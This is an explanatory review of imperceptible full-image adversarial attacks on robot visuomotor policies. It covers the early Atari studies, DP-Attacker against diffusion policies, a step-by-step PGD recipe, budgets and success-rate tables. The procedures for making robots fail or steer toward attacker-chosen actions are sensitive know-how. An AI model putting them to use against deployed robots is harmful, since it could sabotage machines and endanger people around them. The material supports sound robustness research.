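# Full-image imperceptible perturbation attacks on robot visuomotor policies and their practical limits

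## What is a full-image perturbation attack on a robot policy?

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes with other inputs, directly into robot movements. Engineers commonly train one by behaviour cloning, in which people steer the robot through a task, such as lifting a cube or fitting a nut over a peg, and the network learns to reproduce their movements from the recorded images. These policies share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. A small change to the input, computed to mislead the network, can produce a badly wrong output even though the image looks much the same to a person.

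A full-image perturbation attack exploits that weakness by adding faint noise to every pixel of the camera image. The attacker keeps the change to each pixel within a small limit, called the budget. Some papers call this a global attack. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, tested it on game-playing networks in 2017, and later applied it to robots. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) reduced a simulated arm's success rate at lifting a cube from 100% to zero with changes of at most 3% of the pixel range.

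### One control cycle

In the cube-lifting task, the noise enters through the camera images. One camera views the table from the side and another sits on the robot's hand. If the policy uses the two latest frames from each, it receives four images per cycle, often together with readings of the arm's own position. From that one observation, it predicts an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. Each action in this task has seven numbers, six for how the gripper moves and turns and one for opening or closing it. Chunks can be long. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed their attack in *One Patch, Many Policies* using a policy that outputs 32 seven-number actions at a time. The robot usually executes only the first few actions before the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

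The attacker perturbs each image after the camera records it and before the policy receives it. Software under the attacker's control adds a grid of small numbers, δ, to the image and clips the result to the valid pixel range. If the policy takes four images, the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each. The attack changes only the images. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025), for example, left the arm's position readings unchanged, and its attacker could not alter the network's weights.

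### The definition and the budget

Write o for the image, π for the policy and a* for the action that the robot ought to take. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks on policies that also take a written instruction, give the general form of the problem. Without the instruction, and with the limit that most robot papers use, it reads:

maximise D(π(o + δ), a*) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

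D measures the distance between two actions, such as the squared difference. The attacker rarely knows the ideal action a*, so they use a substitute. Chen and colleagues used the policy's own output on the clean image when they computed noise during a run, and the recorded human demonstration when they computed it beforehand.

The constraint limits the largest change to any single pixel value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the max norm). It does not limit how many pixels change, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε.

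Papers state ε either as a fraction of the pixel range or in grey levels out of 255. Most digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 0.03 of the range is 0.03 × 255 = 7.65 grey levels. If the perturbed image must be stored in 8 bits, values can change only by whole levels and the limit is 7. The other common budget, 8/255, is nearly the same, at 0.031 of the range. An ε quoted without its range can mislead. The best-known picture in the field, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), uses ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one grey level after that network's own conversion of the image. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level would be 0.0039.

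### Why many small changes add up

Seven grey levels out of 255 sounds like too little to move a robot arm off course. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why it can be enough with a model that has no hidden layers at all. Suppose one command, the sideways speed of the gripper, is just a weighted sum of pixel values. To push it up as far as the budget allows, the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. With four pixels and ε = 0.03:

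| Pixel | Weight | Change | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.020 | +0.03 | +0.00060 |
| 2 | −0.010 | −0.03 | +0.00030 |
| 3 | +0.005 | +0.03 | +0.00015 |
| 4 | −0.005 | −0.03 | +0.00015 |
| Total | | | +0.00120 |

The total change in the output is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight (here 0.01) and n is the number of pixel values. With four pixels, the change is tiny. The simulated cameras in Kalra and colleagues' experiments produce images of 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 21,168. With the same average weight size, the output moves by 0.03 × 0.01 × 21,168, or about 6.35. If speed commands run from −1 to 1, that is more than three times the full range, even though no pixel value has changed by more than 0.03.

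Random noise of the same strength has much less effect, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. The damage therefore comes much more from the direction of the noise than from its strength. If each of the 21,168 values moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the output of this toy model typically shifts by about 0.05. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in robot experiments. On a task in which the arm moves a can from one bin to another, they measured 92% success with clean images, 88% with random noise, and 0% with noise computed for each image and aimed at a chosen wrong action.

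A real policy has many layers and no single list of weights, so the attack uses the policy's gradient instead. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would increase the error. The fast gradient sign method, also from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by ε in that direction in one step. This step is optimal for the linear model but only approximately so for a deep network, so most attacks on robots use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each and clips the result to the budget. Chen and colleagues took 50 steps of 0.001875. Sixteen steps in one direction would use up a budget of 0.03, which leaves the other 34 for revising the pattern.

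Researchers disagree about how well the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly around a given image, and found many separate linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version, so the assumption is false as stated. Adding up small effects over thousands of pixels is still a good way to explain why a tiny perturbation budget can be enough, but it poorly predicts how large the effect on a particular network will be.

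### What the attacker has to decide

Attacks with the same budget can require very different knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the target policy, which in practice means having its weights. A black-box attacker cannot, and may instead compute the noise on a different policy and hope that it transfers. Kalra and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the training algorithm and network architecture but not the weights, and works on a substitute policy of the same type. The term "black-box" also covers different levels of access. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack with physical patches, the black-box attacker may send images and instructions to the target policy and see the predicted actions, which is much more access than an attacker relying on transfer has.

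The noise can also be fresh or fixed. An online attack computes a new perturbation for each image while the robot runs, so it needs the gradients, and the time to use them, in the middle of the task. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, computed beforehand and added to every image. Formally the attacker now maximises an average over a whole set of recorded images:

maximise the average of L(π(o + δ), a) over recorded pairs (o, a), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

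Here L is the policy's training loss. Kalra and colleagues start from δ = 0, sum the gradients over the demonstrations, move δ a small step according to the sign of the sum, clip it to the budget and repeat. Because they use the same δ on every image, it can never do better on a particular image than the best perturbation for that image at the same budget. But the attacker finishes all the heavy computation before the robot starts.

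An attack is untargeted if the attacker wants the policy to output any wrong action, and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one. In the formula, a targeted attacker minimises the distance to the chosen action instead of maximising the distance to the correct one. Chen and colleagues used a crude target, an action with every component set to one.

### Full-image is not the same as digital

Papers often conflate how much of the image an attack changes with where the attacker acts. A localised attack changes only one region, and *CertVLA* (2026), which proposes a defence with guarantees, defines the attacker as free to replace that region's pixels with anything. A digital attack edits image data after capture, while a physical attack changes the scene, the light or the camera.

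Chen and colleagues' scheme has two branches, "hacking the scene camera" with full-image noise and "hacking the scene" with a patch, but a localised attack can also be digital. *TAPDreamer* (2026) attacks policies that predict future observations along with actions. It replaces the pixels of a fixed region before the image reaches the network, so the attacker needs write access to the image data, just as a full-image attacker does. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) steers a robot by switching between prepared overlays in its camera stream. Each overlay covers a quarter of the image and changes pixel values by up to 64 grey levels. One of the robots tested was a real wheeled machine driving through real rooms, but the attack was still digital because the overlays were inserted into the camera stream.

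A full-image change can also be physical. A change of lighting alters every pixel without access to the software, and Li and colleagues count light patterns aimed at a camera as physical interventions.

| | Digital: edits the image data | Physical: changes scene, light or camera |
|---|---|---|
| Full-image | Faint noise on every pixel (Chen and colleagues; Kalra and colleagues) | Changed lighting; light aimed at the lens |
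| Localised | Region replaced or overlaid in the stream (*TAPDreamer*; Yin and colleagues) | Printed patch or textured object in the workspace |

The attacks with dramatic results in simulation are in the top left cell. When judged for realism, they are usually compared with attacks in the bottom right cell, which differ in both coverage and point of entry.

### A wrong action changes the next image

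A robot policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike those of a classifier labelling separate photographs. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes the attacked loop in two steps, which also apply directly to full-image noise. The policy computes an action from the altered frame, and that action, applied to the current state of the world, produces the next state. The cameras then record the new state, so if the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left, the next image shows it there, perhaps in a position that no demonstration covered. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, list this build-up of small errors among the differences between attacks on robots and attacks on text models.

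The same loop lets a robot recover, because it can use each new image to correct the last error if the attack has stopped or has failed on that frame. Yin and colleagues' robots returned to their trained behaviour with the next action chunk once the overlay was gone. On real hardware, trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy can also absorb part of a wrong command, according to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025). A robot that executes more actions before taking a new image follows a bad prediction for longer and corrects it later.

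A large error in the predicted action does not by itself mean a failed task, so researchers run the whole task many times (50 runs per condition in Chen and colleagues' case) and report the success rate. One of their results suggests how much the loop matters. When the noise was recomputed for each image, a cube-lifting policy succeeded in 62% of runs under the untargeted attack but only 2% under the targeted one. A likely reason, though the paper does not test it, is that untargeted noise may push the arm in different directions from one cycle to the next, so the errors partly cancel, while a targeted attack pushes it the same way every time.

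### The claim to be tested

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a textured object that lures a robot arm towards it, sums up the usual view of how these attacks developed. Early work altered a few pixels or the entire image. Patches then confined the perturbation to something printable, "to enhance real-world deployability". On this view, full-image attacks are effective but less realistic than localised ones. Chen and colleagues, however, listed their fixed perturbation, fed in through a hacked camera, among "practical attacks" alongside the physical patch, although they ran every experiment in simulation.

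Full-image and localised attacks differ less than the usual view implies. Lee and colleagues also needed white-box gradients to compute their texture, so both kinds of attack can require knowledge of the model. A localised attack inside the camera stream needs the same access as a full-image one. The usual view is most plausible for digital full-image noise compared with a physical patch or object. For similar knowledge of the policy, the noise lowers the success rate at least as much, but it requires control of the robot's camera data, which few attackers would have.

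## What did the first attacks show?

Researchers first attacked policies of this kind in video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained networks to play Atari games from the screen image, then added faint noise to that image during play. Their policies came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a score instead of copying a person. The attack does not depend on how the network learned, because it needs a trained network, an input image and a gradient.

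### From labels to preferred actions

The fast gradient sign method, as Goodfellow and colleagues designed it for classifiers, starts from an image o, its correct label y and a loss J that measures how badly the network's output fits the label. The perturbation is

δ = ε × sign(∇ₒJ)

The gradient ∇ₒJ has one number per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether that number is positive or negative. A pixel that matters a thousand times more than its neighbour therefore changes by the same ε. Each pixel has its own limit, so changing the weaker one less would not let the attacker change the stronger one more. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Huang and colleagues chose this method because it takes little computation, and accepted that slower methods might do more damage.

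Game frames, unlike a classifier's test images, have no labels giving the correct move, so Huang and colleagues treated the policy's preferred action as correct. Suppose a policy gives weights of 0.7 to "up", 0.2 to "stay" and 0.1 to "down". With "up" as the label, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If the noise lowers the weight on "up" to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.20 and the policy may choose another action. The attack is untargeted because the attacker does not choose which action that is. It also assumes that the policy plays well. On a frame where the preferred action is a mistake, the noise may push the policy towards a better move.

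The attack needed an extra step for one of the three training algorithms in the study, the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates the future reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, a tiny change to one pixel might lower the first to 1.999 without changing the choice. The gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. Huang and colleagues used a softmax function to convert the estimates into smooth weights (about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 in this example) and took the gradient of those. They did this only to compute the noise, and the policy under attack still picked the action with the highest estimate.

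### The Atari experiments

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Besides DQN, the team trained policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update may change the policy, and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which many copies of the player learn in parallel. Each network received the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with values scaled from 0 to 1, a total of 28,224 input values. For each combination of game and algorithm, the team trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum, though only one policy qualified for Seaquest with A3C.

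For each result, Huang and colleagues averaged the return, or total reward in a game, over ten runs of the policy. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but DQN policies were the most vulnerable to noise spread over the whole image, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The paper plots these returns as curves and gives no table of scores, so the main result cannot be stated much more precisely than "half or more". With ten runs per result and at most three policies per pairing, the ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the finding that all of them fail. A halved return also does not mean that the policy chose wrongly on half the frames. In Pong, one wrong move at the right moment loses the point. Errors build up over a game, as they do on a robot, so an attack of fixed strength can easily be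 far too destructive or too weak, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Huang and colleagues also tried two attackers who lacked the target's weights. One knew the algorithm and the architecture, and computed the noise on another policy trained in the same way (the case that Kalra and colleagues later called grey-box). The other didn't know the algorithm, and used a policy trained with a different one. The noise did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target, but in most games it still lowered the return considerably, especially at larger budgets. Both attackers had access to the game and could train as many substitute policies as they liked, which is much harder to do with a company's warehouse robot than with Atari.

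### A few pixels did more damage than all of them

Huang and colleagues compared the per-pixel limit with two other ways to define a small change. The L2 norm limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. To make the limits comparable, the team set each one to the value its norm would take if every pixel changed by exactly ε. For d input values, that gives an L2 limit of ε√d and an L1 limit of εd.

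The four-pixel model from the previous section shows the difference. Its weights were +0.020, −0.010, +0.005 and −0.005, and ε was 0.03.

| Limit | Best changes to the four pixels | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel at most 0.03 (max norm) | +0.030, −0.030, +0.030, −0.030 | 0.00120 |
| Length at most 0.06 (L2) | +0.051, −0.026, +0.013, −0.013 | 0.00141 |
| Sum at most 0.12 (L1) | +0.120, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00240 |

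The L1 attacker does twice as well as the max-norm attacker by putting the whole budget on the most influential pixel. The L1 attack also caused the largest falls in return on the Atari policies at the same ε. In most cases, noise computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as noise computed on the target. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 input values, the L1 budget is about 28. Turning one value from black to white uses 1 unit of the budget, so the attacker can do that to 28 values, or one in a thousand.

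This result partly follows from how the team matched the budgets. Any perturbation that keeps every pixel within ε also stays within the L2 and L1 limits, so the L1 attacker can use every perturbation open to the max-norm attacker, and others too. The best L1 attack is therefore at least as strong as the best full-image one. The experiment also showed that a crude one-step method finds such attacks on real networks. But changing a few pixels is not necessarily better for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because equal total changes can differ in visibility. In one of the Pong examples, the L1 attack painted a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A person watching the screen could see the fake ball, but the full-image noise was invisible.

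### Less than one grey level

The full-image noise was so faint that ordinary image storage would have erased it. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so the attack moves a pixel at level 100 to 100.255, which rounds back to 100 when software stores the image in 8 bits again. The same happens to every pixel that starts on a whole level. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacked input and the original are indistinguishable once encoded in 8 bits.

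The attacker therefore has to add the noise after the software converts the image to floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions of a level, and before the network reads them. In practice, that means changing memory inside the program that runs the policy. An attacker who controlled only the camera, or the cable that carries its 8-bit images, could not deliver this noise by editing the greyscale image.

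An attacker may be able to get round the limit by changing the original colour image, which Huang and colleagues did not try. The network's greyscale values are weighted averages of red, green and blue, in which red counts for about 30% under the usual formula. Raising a source pixel's red value by one level therefore raises its brightness by about 0.3 of a level, and shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels as well. If the software keeps the fractions during these steps, whole-level changes to the colour image could still produce fractional changes at the network's input.

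Rounding to 8 bits removes only perturbations that change a pixel by less than half a level, or about 0.002. Chen and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 in their robot experiments, 30 times the Atari figure, and nearly all of it survives rounding. The 2017 Atari attack with the smaller budget therefore needs unusually deep access, but the later attacks on robots do not have this weakness.

### The move to robots

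Later in 2017, Melis, Demontis and colleagues tested adversarial images on a robot in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* They targeted the object-recognition software of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid research robot. One network extracted features from the camera image, and a classifier trained on pictures of 28 objects used them to identify what the robot saw. Barely visible noise made the classifier misidentify objects. As a defence, the team proposed refusing to classify any input that looks too unlike the training data. They listed creating such adversarial examples in the real world as one of the open limitations of their work.

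The iCub study extended the classifier results to the kind of images a robot collects, but the harm a wrong label does depends on the software that acts on it. A visuomotor policy maps images directly to actions, without that intermediate step.

Lee and colleagues cite two papers as the early work on attacking manipulation by altering either a few pixels or the entire image. The whole-image paper is *Trade-Off Between Robustness and Rewards Adversarial Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Huang, Choi and Figueroa (not the Huang who wrote the Atari study). It is mainly about a defence, which generates aggressive attacks during training so that the policy can cope with sensor noise, perception failures and physical disturbance. They tested the method on two standard balancing problems, a simulated door-opening task and camera-guided grasping with a seven-jointed arm.

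The perturbations in that study were large by design, so it is poor evidence about imperceptible ones. Its best-known robot figure, 70%, is the success rate of a hardened grasping policy, not of an attack. The policy was trained in simulation and achieved that rate on the real arm without retraining, despite impaired sensors and physical disturbances.

*Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (Alharthi and Brandão, 2024) presents a digital and a physical attack on networks that score candidate grasps. The robot carries out the grasp with the best score, so an attacker who distorts the scores can make the robot choose a bad grasp. The digital attack changed a single pixel through the camera software, and the physical attack put an extra object into the workspace. *Efficient Detection of Pixel-Level Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already described changes to between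 one and five pixels as particularly relevant to robots, and had proposed a network to detect them.

*AdvGrasp* (2025) objects that Alharthi and Brandão attacked the scoring network and not the grasp as a whole, which also depends on forces, torques and friction. The objection has some weight, because predicted scores don't always match whether a grasp holds. A drop in those scores is therefore weaker evidence than a drop in the number of objects lifted. But the robot acts on the scores, so distorting them can be enough to change what it does. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026) describes a method that uses the same sensitivity to make it safer for people to work with the robot, by deliberately manipulating grasp scores with patterns that adapt to the shape of a person's hand.

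### Patches did not simply replace full-image noise

The first study of full-image noise against policies, by Huang and colleagues, also discussed physical attacks. It cited two papers from 2016 that had applied adversarial perturbations to physical objects, and suggested that someone might place paint on a road to confuse a self-driving car's lane-following policy. The study also included an attack that changed only a handful of pixels. The history is often described as progress from digital noise to printable patches, but these ideas were already present in 2016 and in the first study.

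In robotics the order is closer to the reverse. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues published a physical attack on a robotic arm in 2022, a year before Huang, Choi and Figueroa's paper and two years before Alharthi and Brandão's. Lee and colleagues cite it among the demonstrations with printed patches but present the two later papers as the early work. They also cite the diffusion-policy study by Chen and colleagues only for its patch, although that study introduced both full-image noise and a patch.

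The usual labels are also confusing. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* divides attacks into "single-image" attacks, which spread over the whole image, and "image-agnostic" attacks, which it equates with patches. A universal perturbation fits neither group, because it covers the whole image and works on many images. Researchers were still developing full-image attacks on robots in 2024, after printable attacks existed, so the order of publication is not evidence that the field had dropped full-image attacks as unrealistic.

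## How are policies that generate actions by denoising attacked?

The Atari networks turned a screen image into an action in a single pass, so one gradient was enough to attack them. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, guided by the camera image, until it has a usable sequence of actions. Chen and colleagues developed DP-Attacker, a set of methods they believed were the first attacks on such policies in robotics. Their main problem was getting a useful gradient out of that long process.

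### Why the direct attack works badly

Write aₖ for the action chunk with k denoising steps still to go. At each step a neural network f predicts the noise in the chunk from the chunk itself, the step number and the image o. The policy subtracts a share of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise:

aₖ₋₁ = αₖ × (aₖ − λₖ × f(aₖ, k, o) + fresh noise)

The policy's designer fixes αₖ and λₖ in advance, and these set the size of each step. There can be many steps. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used 100 steps in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, with trained policies from the same public release that Chen and colleagues attacked.

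The direct ("end-to-end") attack uses PGD to search for the δ that moves the finished action π(o + δ) as far as possible from a good action a*. Every denoising step takes in both the image and the previous step's output, so the gradient has to pass back through the network 100 times. With 50 PGD steps, a single observation requires 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

Randomness is the other obstacle. The attacker computes the gradient for one series of random draws, but the policy makes new draws when it computes the robot's action, so a perturbation tuned to the first series may do much less damage.

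### Attacking the noise prediction instead

DP-Attacker avoids the chain by reusing the loss that engineers minimise when they train a diffusion policy. In training, they take a demonstrated chunk, add noise z of a random strength k, and adjust the network's weights so that it predicts z. This needs one pass through the network per example. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

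untargeted: maximise the average of ‖f(a* + z, k, o + δ) − z‖² over δ

targeted: minimise the average of ‖f(a_target + z, k, o + δ) − z‖² over δ

Both averages run over random z and k, and both attacks keep |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

A simplified example, with a one-number action chunk and no scaling factors, shows why a wrong noise prediction changes the action. Suppose the good action is 0.2 and the added noise is 0.5, so the network receives 0.7. If the network correctly predicts 0.5, subtracting that prediction leaves 0.2. An untargeted attacker changes the image until the prediction is wrong. If the network then predicts 0.1, subtraction leaves 0.6.

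Now suppose the attacker wants the action 1.0. They add the same noise, 0.5, to that action and give the network the result, 1.5. With the clean image, a well-trained network predicts noise of about 1.3, because subtracting that leaves the good action, 0.2. The attacker changes the image until the network predicts 0.5, which leaves 1.0. The prediction is now correct for the attacker's action, as if someone had demonstrated that action for this image.

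Earlier attacks on image generators used almost the same loss, but they perturbed the picture that the model was denoising. A robot policy of this kind denoises an action, and the camera image only guides the denoising. The attacker must therefore supply an action to add noise to, which is why a* or a_target appears in the formulas.

The attacker wants to change the final action, which the substitute loss does not measure. The untargeted version evaluates the network only on noisy copies of the good action. Once an attack begins to work, the partly denoised chunk moves away from those copies, and the loss becomes a poor predictor of what happens next. The targeted version evaluates the network on noisy copies of the attacker's action, which are the inputs it will receive if the attack succeeds.

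### The PGD loop step by step

For an online attack, the attacker carries out these steps on each new observation:

1. Set δ to zero, and choose the action to build on. For an untargeted attack this is the policy's own output on the clean image, and for a targeted attack it is the attacker's action.
2. Draw random noise z and a random step number k between 1 and the total number of denoising steps, and add the noise to the action.
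3. Add δ to the image, clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1, and run the network once to get its noise prediction.
4. Compute the squared difference between the prediction and z, and its gradient with respect to each pixel value.
5. Move each value of δ by 0.001875 in the direction that raises the error, or lowers it if the attack is targeted.
6. Clip each value of δ to the range from −0.03 to 0.03, then return to step 2 with new random draws. Stop after 50 rounds.

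The clipping in step 6 is the projection in "projected gradient descent". Because each round uses new draws, the final δ reflects up to 50 different noise levels, so the attacker estimates the average in the formula without computing it in full.

The universal version uses the same loop, but in each round the attacker draws 64 pairs of images and actions from the policy's training set. The steps are much smaller, at 0.0001, so a pixel needs at least 300 of them to reach the limit. Chen and colleagues ran ten passes over the data and prepared one pattern for each of the policy's image inputs. This attack requires the training data as well as the weights, and Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has both.

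### Results on six simulated tasks

The targets were policies that Chi and colleagues had released with their 2023 paper on diffusion policy. They covered six tasks: Lift (lifting a cube), Can (moving a can between bins), Square (fitting a nut over a peg), PushT (using a rod to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface onto a marked area), Transport (moving a hammer with two arms), and Toolhang (building a small stand and hanging a tool on it with one arm). Some policies learned only from skilled demonstrators, and others from demonstrators of mixed skill. The denoising network was either a transformer or a convolutional network (CNN). There were 20 policies in total, each with 50 runs per condition.

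The table covers the policies that learned from skilled demonstrators. Each cell gives the transformer's result, then the CNN's, in per cent. The figures are success rates except for PushT, where they are the average maximum share of the marked area that the block covered.

| Task | Clean | Random noise | Universal, untargeted | Universal, targeted | Online, untargeted | Online, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
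| PushT | 75 / 83 | 66 / 87 | 39 / 73 | 46 / 68 | 19 / 48 | 10 / 45 |
| Can | 92 / 98 | 88 / 100 | 10 / 0 | 8 / 20 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Lift | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 62 / 100 | 2 / 100 |
| Square | 92 / 94 | 82 / 94 | 4 / 62 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 54 |
| Transport | 86 / 88 | 84 / 84 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 66 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Toolhang | 86 / 80 | 82 / 72 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

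Under the targeted online attack, 16 of the 20 policies succeeded in at most 10% of runs. The other four were all CNNs, and the two trained on Lift still succeeded in every run. Chen and colleagues report the CNN results in an appendix, where they note that these models are harder to attack. Their headline drop from 100% to zero comes from a transformer trained on Lift with data from the mixed group of demonstrators. The paper's evidence is therefore stronger for its transformer policies than for diffusion policies in general.

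The CNN's resistance on Lift has limits, though. With about twice the budget (16/256, or 0.0625), Patil and colleagues' universal perturbation reduced a CNN diffusion policy's success rate on Lift from 100% to zero.

The random-noise baseline is slightly weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 and clipped it at 0.03, so the average change is about 0.019. Noise at the full limit on every pixel would have been a fairer match. But this weakness is much too small to explain the gap in most rows.

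The attacks worked best on difficult tasks. On Toolhang, which requires precise insertion, a fixed pattern reduced success to zero with both networks. Lift tolerates larger errors in the arm's movement, as Patil and colleagues point out, so an attack can distort the actions considerably before the robot drops or misses the cube.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks on Lift

The gap between 62% and 2% success in the Lift transformer's online results is too large to be due to chance. With 50 runs, a measured 62% is compatible with true success rates from roughly 48% to 74%.

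The substitute loss may be another reason, besides errors that cancel from one control cycle to the next. The untargeted attack worsens the network's predictions near the good action but doesn't control which action chunk results, and the robot can still complete Lift with many of the possible chunks. The targeted attack pulls the chunk towards a single extreme action. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

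Targeted attacks are sometimes weaker than untargeted ones. On Square with the CNN, the policy's success rate was 54% under the targeted online attack and 38% under the untargeted one. Under universal attacks, the Lift transformer's success rate was 94% for targeted and 80% for untargeted.

A low success rate doesn't show that the policy produced the attacker's chosen action, so Chen and colleagues also measured how close the predicted actions came to a target. They chose a point on the PushT surface and a gripper position in the Can task, and attacked the CNN policies with larger budgets. At 0.06 (about 15 grey levels), twice the budget of the main experiment, the attack controlled the predicted actions fairly precisely. They came within 20 units of the target on the PushT surface, which the paper gives as 1,024 units wide, and within 5 cm in the Can task. Yin and colleagues, whose attacker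 steers the policy by switching overlays, later objected that a single disruptive perturbation only diverts the policy from its task.

### Budget, steps and time

Chen and colleagues varied the attack's settings on the same Lift transformer. The success rates suggest that these attacks were untargeted, although Chen and colleagues do not say so.

| Budget | PGD steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 94% |
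| 0.03 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 50 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 50 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 32% |

The two rows with a budget of 0.03 and 50 steps have identical settings, so their two-point difference gives some idea of the variation between runs. A budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, had no effect on this policy. The success rate was still falling at 50 steps, so a longer attack might have lowered it further.

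Chen and colleagues also used the same policy for the comparison with the direct attack. They tried two versions of that attack, both with a budget of 0.03 and 50 PGD steps. One computed the gradient through the full denoising process. The other used DDIM, a shortcut that covers the process in eight larger steps and adds no fresh noise.

| Attack on Lift | Seconds per attack | Success after attack |
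|---|---|---|
| Full chain, untargeted | about 70 | 100% |
| Full chain, targeted | about 67 | 52% |
| Eight-step chain, untargeted | about 6.5 | 90% |
| Eight-step chain, targeted | about 5.8 | 24% |
| DP-Attacker, untargeted | about 1.8 | 62% |
| DP-Attacker, targeted | about 1.3 | 2% |

The substitute loss was faster and more damaging. The full chain was the slowest and least damaging, even though its gradient follows the policy's real calculation most closely. Chen and colleagues suspected that the randomness of the process was the cause. The eight-step chain did better than the full chain, which fits that suspicion because it has fewer random draws, but it is also shorter, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

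On PushT, DP-Attacker's only advantage was speed. All three targeted attacks cut the score from 0.75 to 0.11, taking about 45 seconds with the full chain, 4.3 seconds with the eight-step chain and 1.5 seconds with DP-Attacker. The caption nevertheless claims better attack results for DP-Attacker. Results from both tasks support the claim that it is faster, but the evidence that it does more damage comes only from Lift.

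The timings also suggest that the published pseudocode differs from the program Chen and colleagues ran. In the pseudocode, an untargeted attacker recomputes the policy's clean output in each of the 50 rounds. With 100 denoising steps, that would add 5,000 passes through the network, yet the untargeted attack took only half a second longer than the targeted one. The program probably computed the clean output once, as in step 1 above, or used a faster sampler.

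### Does the image encoder fail?

Before denoising starts, the policy's image encoder condenses the camera images into a list of numbers called features. The denoising network receives only these features. Studies of image generators had traced the success of similar attacks to the encoder, and Chen and colleagues suspected that robot policies had the same weakness.

The paper reports the squared distance between the encoder's features for clean and perturbed versions of 1,000 training images. It does this for two CNN policies, one for Can, where the attack succeeds, and one for Lift, where it fails. Adversarial noise moved the features much further than random noise of the same nominal strength, and the large shifts coincided with successful attacks. The paper concludes that the encoder is the part under attack.

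This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The perturbation can reach the denoising network only through the encoder, so every successful attack must change the encoder's features. The two policies also have separately trained encoders, so distances in their feature spaces may not be comparable. A correlation across two policies cannot show whether the encoder is unusually fragile or the denoising network reacts too strongly to modest changes.

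A comparison on another kind of model suggests that an attack's success depends on the direction in which it moves the encoder's features, as well as how far it moves them. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) attacked π0, a vision-language-action model (a large policy that takes images and a written instruction), with patches in the view of the robot's wrist camera. A patch optimised to disrupt the encoder's features broke about 25% of the tasks that the robot could otherwise do, while a smaller patch optimised against the denoising process broke 99.8%. Both attacks used patches, so the result is only indirect evidence about full-image noise.

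### Early or late denoising steps?

DP-Attacker picks the denoising step k at random from the whole process. If the policy is more vulnerable at some steps than at others, an attacker could save time by concentrating on those. Patil and colleagues recommend the late steps, but Tae and Lee found that the early ones were decisive.

In both attacks, the attacker computes the perturbation using only some of the denoising steps, but the policy uses the perturbed image at every step.

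Patil and colleagues argue that the action chunk is still almost random at the start of denoising, so gradients computed then are wasted. Their attack runs PGD during the later part of denoising to push the partly denoised chunk away from its clean counterpart or towards a target. They took the idea from attacks on image editing. They say their attack takes 80% less effort than Chen and colleagues' and is no less effective.

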